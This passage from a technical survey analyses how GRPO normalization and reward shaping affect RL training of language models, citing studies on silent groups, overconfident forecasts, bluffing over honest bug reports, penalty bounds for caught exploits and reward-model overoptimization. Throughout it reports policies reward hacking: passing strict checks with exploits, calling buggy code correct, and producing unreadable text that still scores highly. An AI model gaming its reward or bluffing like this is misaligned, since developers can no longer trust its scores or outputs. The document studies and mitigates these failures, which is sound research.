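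This fits the prediction that exploits gain most when few other answers pass. However, the groups with few passes also had a higher proportion of exploits. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the strict checks in those groups caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% in random groups. The runs also began when about a quarter of all answers were already exploits, so they don't show how a rare exploit spreads. The claim that the division helps rare exploits take over is therefore still an inference from the formula. A direct test would start from a rare exploit and train with and without the division.

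### Groups that give no signal

As with the fixed pass mark, a group gives no update when all its answers are right or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. The probability of one is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group of answers gives no learning signal if all of them are correct or all are wrong. For a group of eight, the chance of this is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 66% at 5% or 95%. On Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, compared with 17% of groups of 64.

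As p approaches 1, mixed groups become rare and the updates fade, so training on a mastered prompt stops naturally without a separate rule. But the update is also zero on prompts the policy never solves. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 37% and 98% of groups had uniform rewards, depending on model size. In a run with a 2-billion-parameter model, 98% of groups contained only failures, and ordinary training ended with a 0.0% success rate. Training the same model to anticipate what its attempts would later reveal, including their mistakes, raised the rate to 60.6% with the same number of attempts.

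The update also vanishes if all eight answers use the same exploit. A run can therefore look finished when the policy has learned the task, cannot begin to learn it, or has settled on cheating. Distinguishing these cases requires both the raw scores and an independent check.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all get the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full. According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), this kind of filtering can double or triple the number of answers the policy must generate per step.

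Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, among mixed groups, the mean-centered advantage is on average too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. Right answers to hard prompts therefore receive too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts receive too small a penalty. This bias arises because the average excludes silent groups, so it does not contradict the baseline identity. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

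With groups of eight answers and a success rate of 10%, a right answer scores 0.90 above the policy's average, but its mean advantage in mixed groups is 0.79. At a success rate of 90%, it scores 0.10 above the average, but its mean advantage in mixed groups is 0.17. The advantage at 10% is below 0.90 almost entirely because of the constant factor of 7/8, which applies to every prompt. The advantage at 90% is above 0.10 because the mean excludes groups in which all eight answers were right and received zero.

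Yang and colleagues state that the bias disappears when averaged over all groups, including silent ones. The undivided update therefore still follows ∇p, as the identity implies. Filtering out silent groups doesn't change this if their replacements come from other randomly drawn prompts, because the silent groups would have contributed nothing.

One proposed remedy gives more weight to hard prompts, judging difficulty against a record of the policy's recent accuracy. It improved results on five math benchmarks. The improvement may come from the extra weight itself rather than from correcting an error, since there is no error when all groups are counted.

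### Small gaps at full strength

Scores from a reward model can take any value, so they almost never tie. Suppose four answers score 6.00, 6.01, 6.01 and 6.02. Their standard deviation is only 0.0071, so standardization turns them into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same values it would give for scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the best answer's advantage would be 0.01 in the first group and 1 in the second.

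Some versions of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens the magnification only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

Random scoring errors make the updates noisier but mostly cancel over many groups, whereas a consistent bias in the scorer does not. Late in training, when the answers to a prompt have become similar, that bias may account for most of the remaining difference in their scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales up even small differences, so the updates don't taper off on their own, and over-optimization can continue until the developer stops training.

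*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in models that generate images from text. The images in a group often received nearly identical scores, and the division turned the small differences into large advantages. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage." With one scorer, HPSv2, training led to over-saturated images. *Pref-GRPO* proposes replacing each image's score with the share of the other images in its group that it beats in pairwise comparisons.

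The over-saturation shows reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the division caused it. A scorer that gives saturated colors higher scores would push the policy toward them even without the division, though more weakly once the gaps between scores became small.

### Forecasts that become too confident

The division can also change which behavior is best. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the policy sometimes forecasts 70% and sometimes 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so the honest forecast of 70% has the highest expected reward.

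The 90% forecast earns 0.25 more than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't. Its average gain is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ −0.15, so the policy should choose 70%.

Now take a group with half its answers at each forecast. All the answers are scored on the same outcome, so after standardization the 90% forecast receives +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Its large loss in the rarer case therefore counts no more than its small gain in the more common one. On average it receives 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the policy moves toward 90%.

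Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in training. In their first experiment, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability that the answer was yes. A very small policy picked a forecast between 1% and 99%. With GRPO, it ended up forecasting 1% for categories with a probability below 50% and 99% for those above. Without the division, its forecasts matched the true rates.

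The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to forecast whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. The rewards came from real laboratory results. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the event occurred, and the accuracy when forecasts above 50% count as yes.

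| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Removing only the division fixed the problem in both settings, which is strong evidence that the division caused it. Bereket and Leskovec explain that the error grows during training because, once most forecasts are above 50%, the rewards in a group vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. GRPO then divides the penalties for overconfidence by a larger number than the gains, which pushes the forecasts even higher.

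### Safe bluffs and risky honesty

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a policy that must choose between a safe false answer and a risky honest one. In one task, the model says whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns a reward of b, because tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. The answer "buggy" earns r only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. The safe false answer, or bluff, is to call a buggy function "correct".

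If honest attempts succeed with probability p, they earn pr on average, and subtracting the group mean favors honesty when pr is greater than b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, code, and math problems where the safe answer was "I don't know." They trained without the division, and no run with pr/b above 1 ended in widespread bluffing.

Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because training raised p before bluffs had replaced the honest attempts. With one model at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell, then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. In four control runs, the reward for an honest attempt was random, with the same average at the start, so better attempts earned nothing extra. All four collapsed into bluffing.

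For that same model, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would lower the threshold from r = 1.30b to r = b. They did not train with the division to confirm this.

This could happen in a simplified case where b is 1, r is 1.1, and honest attempts always succeed on 77% of programs and always fail on the rest. In groups split evenly between bluffs and attempts, without dividing by the standard deviation, an attempt's advantage is 0.05 when attempts succeed and −0.5 when they fail. The average is −0.08, which favors bluffing. With the division, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the average is 0.54, which favors honest attempts.

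Here, dividing by the group's standard deviation helps honesty for the same reason it made the forecasts overconfident. When a group is split evenly between two reward values, the resulting scores depend on which answers got the higher reward, but not on how much higher it was. This helps when the intended behavior wins often by small margins, but does harm when an action should be avoided because of rare, large losses.

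### The largest possible penalty

A developer who catches an exploit might give it an enormous negative reward, but the division limits what this can achieve. Suppose one answer lies a distance D below the group mean. The other G − 1 answers must then lie above the mean by D in total. Their squared deviations are smallest when they share this distance equally, so the squared deviations of the whole group add up to at least

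D² + D²/(G − 1) = D² · G/(G − 1)

Dividing by G and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of at least D/√(G − 1). The low answer's advantage is −D divided by the standard deviation, so it cannot fall below −√(G − 1). For a group of eight, the limit is −2.65. If seven answers score 1 and the exploit scores −1, the exploit's advantage is −2.65, and it would be the same if the exploit scored −1,000.

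Li and colleagues prove the same result for a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, which puts the limit for eight answers at −2.47. They also show that as the penalty grows, the advantages of all the other answers in the group approach the same small positive value. Training therefore reinforces any exploits among them that the check missed.

The bound defeats a standard way of saving money on checks, which is to check only a fraction of the answers and enlarge each penalty to make up for the exploits that go unchecked. Without the division, this method gives the right update on average. Li and colleagues checked 28% of the passing answers in the arithmetic task, and exploits fell below 1% in every run. With the division, 19% of answers were still exploits at the end of a single run. Correcting the advantages after standardization avoids the bound.

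A penalty can also be too small to have any effect. If the only passing answers in a group are exploits, giving them the ordinary failing score makes all the rewards equal, so the group provides no training signal. On the programming task, Li and colleagues used that score when checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, and 46% of answers were still exploits at the end. They then set the score for exploits as far below the failing score as the passing score is above it, which reverses the sign of every advantage in such a group. With the same rule for choosing groups, exploits fell to 0.04%.

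### The case for dividing

Standardizing scores puts prompts on a comparable scale. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a prompt with scores from 0 to 100 would dominate the update over one with scores from 0 to 1 merely because its scale is larger.

Right-or-wrong rewards are already on the same scale for every prompt, so the argument over standardizing them concerns difficulty. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) start from an earlier result that the improvement available from a prompt is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt. By that measure, a prompt with a 5% success rate offers about a fifth as much improvement as one at 50%. They show that after standardization, the leading term of the bound is the same for every prompt that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The size of the update still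 varies, but only in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so the update from the prompt at 5% is 44% as large as the update from the one at 50%.

Liu and colleagues then applied this square-root weighting to a different method, in which a model learns from its own predictions after seeing feedback. The square-root weighting worked better there than weighting by p(1 − p). This result supports the weighting but does not test the division in GRPO.

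Bay and Yearick compared GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards on 6,000 simulated prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. The policies for the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation omits an effect found in real language models, where training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. The division also at least doubles every update, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward never exceeds one half. If both versions used the same step size, part of the difference would come from faster learning overall.

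Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025) argue in *BNPO* that the division also makes updates less noisy when rewards vary widely, but their results on four math benchmarks show little practical benefit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% with GRPO and 38.9% with a method that only subtracts the mean, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% with both. In Li and colleagues' arithmetic task, training with audits gave 4 to 11 points more correct answers without the division, although the answers were longer.

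Benchmarks that count right answers would also miss the harm to forecasts, which left accuracy nearly unchanged.

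## Rewards that depend on the other answers

GRPO compares answers only after the scorer has rewarded each one separately. Some newer methods make the comparison part of the reward. A judge may reward a story for beating another story from the same group, or a developer may add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest. The same answer can then earn different rewards in different groups.

### Writing-Zero and its temporary reference

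In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on writing requests, mostly in Chinese, such as a farewell card for a cat. No program can check whether such a text is well written, so they used a language model as a judge to compare two texts. The judge writes criteria for the request, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. Only the order of the two scores affects training.

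Their method, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), takes four steps for each prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of texts.
2. The program picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares every text with the reference. A text gets +1 if it scores higher and −1 otherwise.
4. The program uses these numbers directly as advantages.

If four texts have true qualities of 2, 3, 3 and 4, a reference of quality 3 gives the best text a reward of +1 and the rest −1. Qualities of 6, 7, 7 and 8 with a reference of 7 give the same rewards. An unusually strong or weak reference would give nearly every text the same reward, so BRPO skips lopsided groups. With 16 texts, it keeps a prompt only if between 4 and 12 of them beat the reference.

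Jia and colleagues first considered using a good text from an earlier round as the reference. They rejected this because the policy soon writes better texts than that one, and it learns little from comparison with a weaker text. They report no scores for this alternative, so it is unknown how much rejecting it helped.

The table compares Writing-Zero with the same model trained with GRPO using an ordinary reward model. A separate reward model, trained on human judgments, scored the answers to the 211 requests in the test set. WritingBench is a public benchmark. "Explanation" means text in which the model argues that it has met the request.

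| Model | Test set | WritingBench | Mean length | Mean explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.23 | 6.89 | | |
| Reward model with GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 3.84 | 8.29 | 1,292 | 58 |

The model that scored 8.87 was clearly reward hacking. It had begun to produce largely unreadable text, but it still ranked first on WritingBench.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the temporary reference, because the two runs also used different judges. The pairwise judge was less accurate, matching human preferences on 57.5% of pairs in a creative-writing test, against 64.7% for the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on a fixed set of texts seems to be a poor predictor of how reliable a scorer remains when a policy trains against it.

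Human readers saw a smaller difference. Jia and colleagues also applied both methods to a model that had already learned to write from examples. Of 166 pairs of texts, readers preferred BRPO's text in 28, preferred the other method's in 18, and judged 120 equal. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

### A win rate that stays at one half

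*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines one policy's win rate against another as the average probability that an answer y from the first beats an answer y′ from the second:

P(π beats π′) = E[ P(y beats y′) ]

If answers y and y′ come from the same policy and a tie counts as half a win for each side, each answer's average probability of winning is one half. Swapping their names changes nothing, so E[P(y beats y′)] equals E[P(y′ beats y)]. The two probabilities add up to 1 for every pair, so their averages also add up to 1.

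The same holds exactly within a group when the judge compares every pair. Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so the win rates average 50% whatever the quality of the answers. Softening the verdicts doesn't change this average. *S-SPPO* (2026) moves each preference toward 50% when two answers have similar meanings, but their win probabilities still add up to 1.

A policy's win rate against itself therefore cannot measure progress or show when to stop. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns of this about its own training rewards and measures progress with an outside benchmark. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on contests within the group but measures success on its agent tasks by the win rate against a fixed set of answers.

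The updates don't fade by themselves either, because a judge that must pick a winner will pick one even when two answers are equally good. If it slightly but consistently prefers longer answers, the longer one gets a full win each time. A win rate can therefore magnify a small bias, much as dividing by a small standard deviation does.

### Contests and scores from the same judge

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, keeping the judge, prompts and number of steps the same and changing only how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. The model scored 32.13 on their benchmark before training. After one pass through the data, it scored 42.79 with the best of five absolute-scoring methods, 46.25 with rewards based on win rate over all pairs, and 52.28 with the best knockout tournament.

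In the second pass, GRPO with a single overall score per report fell from 38.60 to 32.14, back to its starting level, while the method that used win rate as the reward rose to 50.57. The fall looks like over-optimization. But another method with absolute scores reached 50.71 in the same pass, so comparing reports with each other was not the only way to avoid the fall.

These numbers come from single runs, and after the first pass the tournament scores ranged from about 41 to 52 depending on the format and the number of repeats. The same model supplied the training rewards and judged the benchmark, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's preferences would have scored well on both.

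Zhang and colleagues found that absolute scores crowd together, as *Pref-GRPO* describes for images, and that the judge's random error was about as large as the differences between answers. On travel planning, their tournament method won 41.8% of comparisons with the fixed answers, while GRPO won 16.4%. Part of that gap may be because their judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge read only the final answer.

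### How the baseline changes the objective

Subtracting the group mean is harmless if each reward depends on one answer alone. Gao and colleagues work out what happens when it doesn't. For a group of G answers, they define two quantities for an answer y:

own(y) = E[ r₁ | y₁ = y ]

ext(y) = E[ r₂ + … + r_G | y₁ = y ]

The first is the reward that y can expect for itself. The second, its externality, is the total reward that the other answers can expect when y is in the group. If the developer wants the group's average reward J to be as high as possible, the correct gradient is

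∇J = E[ (own(y) + ext(y)) ∇ log π(y) ]

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation follows, up to a constant factor,

E[ (own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1)) ∇ log π(y) ]

The true gradient credits an answer for raising the rewards of the others. GRPO penalizes it for the same effect.

To prove this, we use the mean reward of the other answers as the baseline, since including the answer itself only rescales the update. The first answer's advantage is then r₁ − (r₂ + … + r_G)/(G − 1). Averaging over the other answers with this one fixed at y turns r₁ into own(y) and the sum into ext(y). With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every y, so the baseline identity removes it. With a group-dependent reward, ext(y) varies with y, so it stays in the update with its minus sign.

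Gao and colleagues describe the result as a tournament. Each answer's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of the others, and these payoffs always add up to zero. In larger groups the factor 1/(G − 1) shrinks, so the weight GRPO gives to an answer's effect on the others' rewards gets closer to zero, but it never becomes positive.

### Two good answers that earn no advantage

Suppose a developer wants answers that are both good and varied. Each answer's reward is q(1 + 2d), where q is its quality and d is its average distance from the other answers, ranging from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

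Two answers of quality 0.8 each earn 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if they are completely different and 0.8 if they are identical. In both cases the two rewards are equal, so subtracting their mean leaves both answers with an advantage of zero, and training does not favor the varied pair.

The bonus can work against variety. If two answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the weaker answer's advantage is −0.1 when they are nearly identical and −0.3 when they are completely different. GRPO therefore penalizes the weaker answer most in the pairs with the most variety.

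Larger groups recover part of a simple bonus for distance. Each pair's distance adds equally to the rewards of both its members, so an answer's bonus appears once in own(y) and once in ext(y), and its correct weight is 2. Under GRPO the weight is 1 − 1/(G − 1). The share that survives is

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

This is zero for two answers, a third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it never reaches one half.

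### Where trained policies ended up

Gao and colleagues tested these predictions by training a 9-billion-parameter model to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from the other answers. The model replied with a single letter, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each option. The table includes Team-GRPO, their corrected method.

| Method | Answers per group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
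|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 54.1% | 28.5% | 13.6% | 3.8% |

Theory predicts 53.7%, 28.7%, 13.8% and 3.7% for the last row. In all 12 runs with an exact formula, the differences from the predicted probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

A second test used survey questions from many countries. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the goal was for its answers to match the real distribution of opinion there. The reward favored popular answers and subtracted a penalty for repeating another answer in the group. With only two answers in the group, a repeat lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the penalty cancels out and only popularity counts.

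GRPO accordingly moved toward the majority answer. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. Its squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49, while Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08. With eight answers per question, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO.

The third test rewarded both quality and variety on open-ended requests. With two answers per group, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO ended at 4.56. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model chose 23 in seven of ten samples. Increasing the variety bonus made the GRPO model's answers even less varied.

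GRPO's first answer was still better, scoring 9.04 for quality against 8.51, so the GRPO model would be the better choice for someone who wants only one answer. But the reward was meant to encourage a good set of answers, and GRPO failed to produce one.

Some of the collapse reflects the setup, since these runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. GRPO also drifted further from the original model, reaching a KL divergence of 123, compared with 54 for Team-GRPO. When Gao and colleagues compared the models at equal divergence, Team-GRPO still produced 1.12 more distinct answers, so drift alone doesn't explain the difference.

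### Correcting the baseline or retuning the bonus

Team-GRPO gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group. If R is the total reward of a set of answers, the advantage of answer k is

Aₖ = R(group) − G/(G − 1) × R(group without answer k)

This equals G times the change that answer k makes to the group's mean reward. The program recalculates the second term with answer k removed from the group, so the term does not depend on that answer and the baseline identity applies again.

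For rewards built from pairwise distances, the recalculation reuses distances the program has already computed, but a judge that scores the whole set at once must be called G more times. The updates are also somewhat noisier than GRPO's.

With only two answers, removing one leaves the other with nothing to be compared to, so the program instead subtracts an estimate of the pair's total reward from the actual total. Suppose both answers have quality 0.8 and the estimate is 3.2, which is the total they would earn at a distance of 0.5. If the answers are completely different, they earn 4.8 in total, and each gets an advantage of 1.6. If they are identical, they earn 1.6 in total, and each gets an advantage of −1.6.

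Sometimes a developer can keep GRPO and enlarge the bonus. This works exactly if both members of a pair receive the same bonus and the group has more than two answers. For a group of G answers, the multiplier is 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. In the four-option test, tripling the bonus in groups of four brought GRPO to almost the same probabilities as Team-GRPO. In groups of two, no multiplier works because none of the bonus survives.

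No multiplier can exactly repair a reward that multiplies quality by distance either, because the better answer gains more from the same distance. But the remaining loss may be small in larger groups. In calculations with such rewards, the best multiplier brought GRPO to 11% of the optimal objective with two answers, 89% with four and 96% with eight. In the open-ended test, Gao and colleagues tried different bonus sizes only in groups of two, so retuning might close some of the gap they found in groups of eight.

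Larger groups do not always help. When the reward was correctness multiplied by the number of different strategies in the group, GRPO reached 67% of Team-GRPO's result with two answers per group but only 44% with eight, because it settled on a single correct strategy.

### When the developer wants a contest

Win rates are a special case because they always average one half across the group, so their total is fixed. Any gain for one answer is an equal loss for the others, which means ext(y) equals a constant minus own(y). The true gradient of the group's total reward is therefore zero, and Team-GRPO would learn nothing on average from such a reward.

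GRPO does learn from it. Substituting this value of ext(y) into the identity gives own(y) a weight of G/(G − 1), which is 2 for two answers and 8/7 for eight. The policy moves toward answers that often beat its current output, as a developer who chooses a contest intends. Gao and colleagues therefore call the amplification harmless when the win rate is the only reward. When there is also an ordinary reward, such as one for correct formatting, the amplification gives the win rate more weight than the developer specified.

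BRPO produces nearly the same update without a baseline. A text's win rate is its chance of beating a random reference, so comparing it with one such reference gives a noisy estimate of what a full set of comparisons would measure. Skipping lopsided groups changes this somewhat.

*Pref-GRPO* trained an image model on each image's win rate against the others in its group. This raised the model's benchmark score from 61.30 to 69.46, compared with 63.62 for the best method using absolute scores. Its images also did not develop the unnaturally dark style that the absolute-score method produced. As with Writing-Zero, the judge changed along with the form of the reward.

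Rewarding an answer for beating the policy's other answers reduces variety. If the judge's preferences are consistent, the answer that wins most often becomes more likely until the policy gives almost nothing else. That suits a task with one best answer, but not a request for ten story ideas. The loss of variety would not show up in average quality scores.

Preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gao and colleagues show that the update then need not be the gradient of any objective. The answer the policy gives most often can keep changing indefinitely while its win rate stays at 50%.

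## Reward models: a running average against a fixed reference answer

Win rates within a group always average 50%, but a reward model's scores can rise during training. These scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

The developer can give the policy the raw score or first compare it with a baseline. Two common baselines are the policy's own recent scores, which rise as it improves, and the fixed score of a reference answer from a frozen model.

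### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

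Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was d(a − bd). The researchers settled on it with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

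The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, a − b log d − b, is zero, which is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gold score returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far as the peak.

Random errors in the proxy would not usually cause such a fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise, choosing high proxy scores partly selects for positive noise, but the true reward still rises, though more slowly. The fall requires either a different kind of noise or flaws that the policy can exploit.

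Adding a KL penalty did not improve the best gold score at a given distance. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The pattern also appears without a gold model. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on the reward model it was trained against stopped carrying over to the other one.

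Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and ties it to a frozen reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in performance with DPO and two related methods. When the tie to the reference model was weak, policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the training data and then got worse.

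How far a policy can safely go depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified problem in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. They prove that

gain in true reward ≤ s √( 2 min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this limit. More data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%.

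In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold score rose almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

### Six ways to pass on the same score

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared ways of transforming a reward model's score before PPO uses it. They made their starting model by training Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also trained a reward model, which picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They then ran PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 prompts, with a weak KL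 penalty and a deduction for overlong answers.

In the table, r is the reward model's score, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the policy's scores, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The win rate is against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for length and judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. MT-Bench rates conversations from 0 to 10.

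| Method | Reward for the policy | Win rate | Mean length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running mean and deviation | (r − μ) / s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Moving window | r, cut off at μ − s and μ + s | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Running minimum and maximum | (r − min) / (max − min) | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r₈₅) | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
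| Preference as Reward (PAR) | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The last two methods use answers from the frozen starting model. In PAR, r_ref is the score of one such answer to the same prompt, and the program averages over ten such answers. In the log-sigmoid method, r₈₅ is the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the scores of the starting model's answers.

The win rates near zero reflect reward hacking. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, a policy trained on the unshaped score wrote about "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks."

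These figures are from the end of the epoch, after the failed runs had collapsed. Stopping earlier would have given better results for those methods, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of a run's best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). PAR mainly helps by keeping the policy good for longer.

### Why one running comparison worked

Three of the methods compare the policy with its own history. Two failed as badly as the unshaped score, but the third, which scales by the running minimum and maximum (min-max), performed almost as well as PAR. Comparing the policy with its recent behavior therefore did not by itself cause or prevent the collapse.

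Subtracting the running mean serves as a baseline, and dividing by s scales every score by the same factor. Neither step changes how much one prompt counts relative to another, unlike GRPO's standardization within a group. The policy is still rewarded for raising the same flawed score, so it makes sense that the result was the same as with the unshaped reward.

Like standardization, min-max scaling subtracts one number and divides by another, but its divisor is larger. Suppose scores have ranged from −5 to 15 with a standard deviation of 2. Min-max scaling turns one point of r into 0.05, while standardization turns it into 0.5. The KL penalty isn't rescaled, so min-max scaling makes it 20 times as strong relative to the reward, compared with twice as strong under standardization. If the minimum and maximum cover the whole run, each new record high or low shrinks the reward further.

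This explanation is an inference from the formulas, but another result in the study supports it. Raising the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

Fu and colleagues instead emphasize that very large rewards are harder for PPO's critic to predict, which leads to erratic advantages and overly large updates. The critic's errors were smaller and steadier with PAR. Their supporting theorem is too weak to explain this, because it only limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their setting of γ = 0.999. PAR's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their variance can't exceed one quarter, which is a simpler and more useful limit here.

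The moving window keeps each reward close to the policy's average, but the average itself can climb indefinitely. If the policy averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.71, the window cuts off rewards above 3.71. Once the average reaches 7, the cutoff is 7.71. A bound therefore has to stay fixed to limit the average. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling that replaced every score above 5 with 5 did reduce reward hacking.

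A fixed reference was not sufficient either. The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, and the policy trained on it finished slightly below the starting model. This reward differs from PAR in both shape and reference point, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

Min-max scaling and PAR differed most clearly when Fu and colleagues continued training for a second epoch. The win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high and stable with PAR.

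### What the reference answer does

PAR uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores for the policy's answer and a reference answer into the probability that the policy's answer would win. That probability is the reward. PAR is still an absolute reward in the sense used here, because the reference answers come from a frozen model, so an answer's expected reward depends only on the prompt and the answer.

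Using r − r_ref as the reward would only subtract a baseline. Applying the sigmoid after the subtraction changes the objective, because each further point of score then adds less reward as the policy moves ahead of the reference.

If the reference answer scores 3, the four answers that scored 2, 3, 3 and 4 before training earn PAR rewards of 0.27, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.73. Weeks later, the new answers score 6, 7, 7 and 8 and earn 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The gap between the highest and lowest rewards has shrunk from 0.46 to 0.04, whereas standardizing within the group keeps it at 2.83.

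Subtracting the reference score also removes the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Without this subtraction, the policy may begin on a flat part of the sigmoid, where better answers get almost no extra reward. PAR worked about as well with one reference answer as with ten, and a sigmoid of the raw score did substantially worse than either.

The reward model's predicted win probabilities matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference, but became unreliable above that. PAR's sigmoid flattens in roughly the same place, which weakens the incentive to increase the reward further but does not remove it. At 0.8 the sigmoid is still 64% as steep as at its steepest point, and it drops to 19% only at a reward of 0.95.

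A fixed reference also has a drawback. If the policy really improves from an answer worth 7 to one worth 8, the reward rises by only 0.01. The formula doesn't distinguish real progress from exploitation once both are far above the reference.

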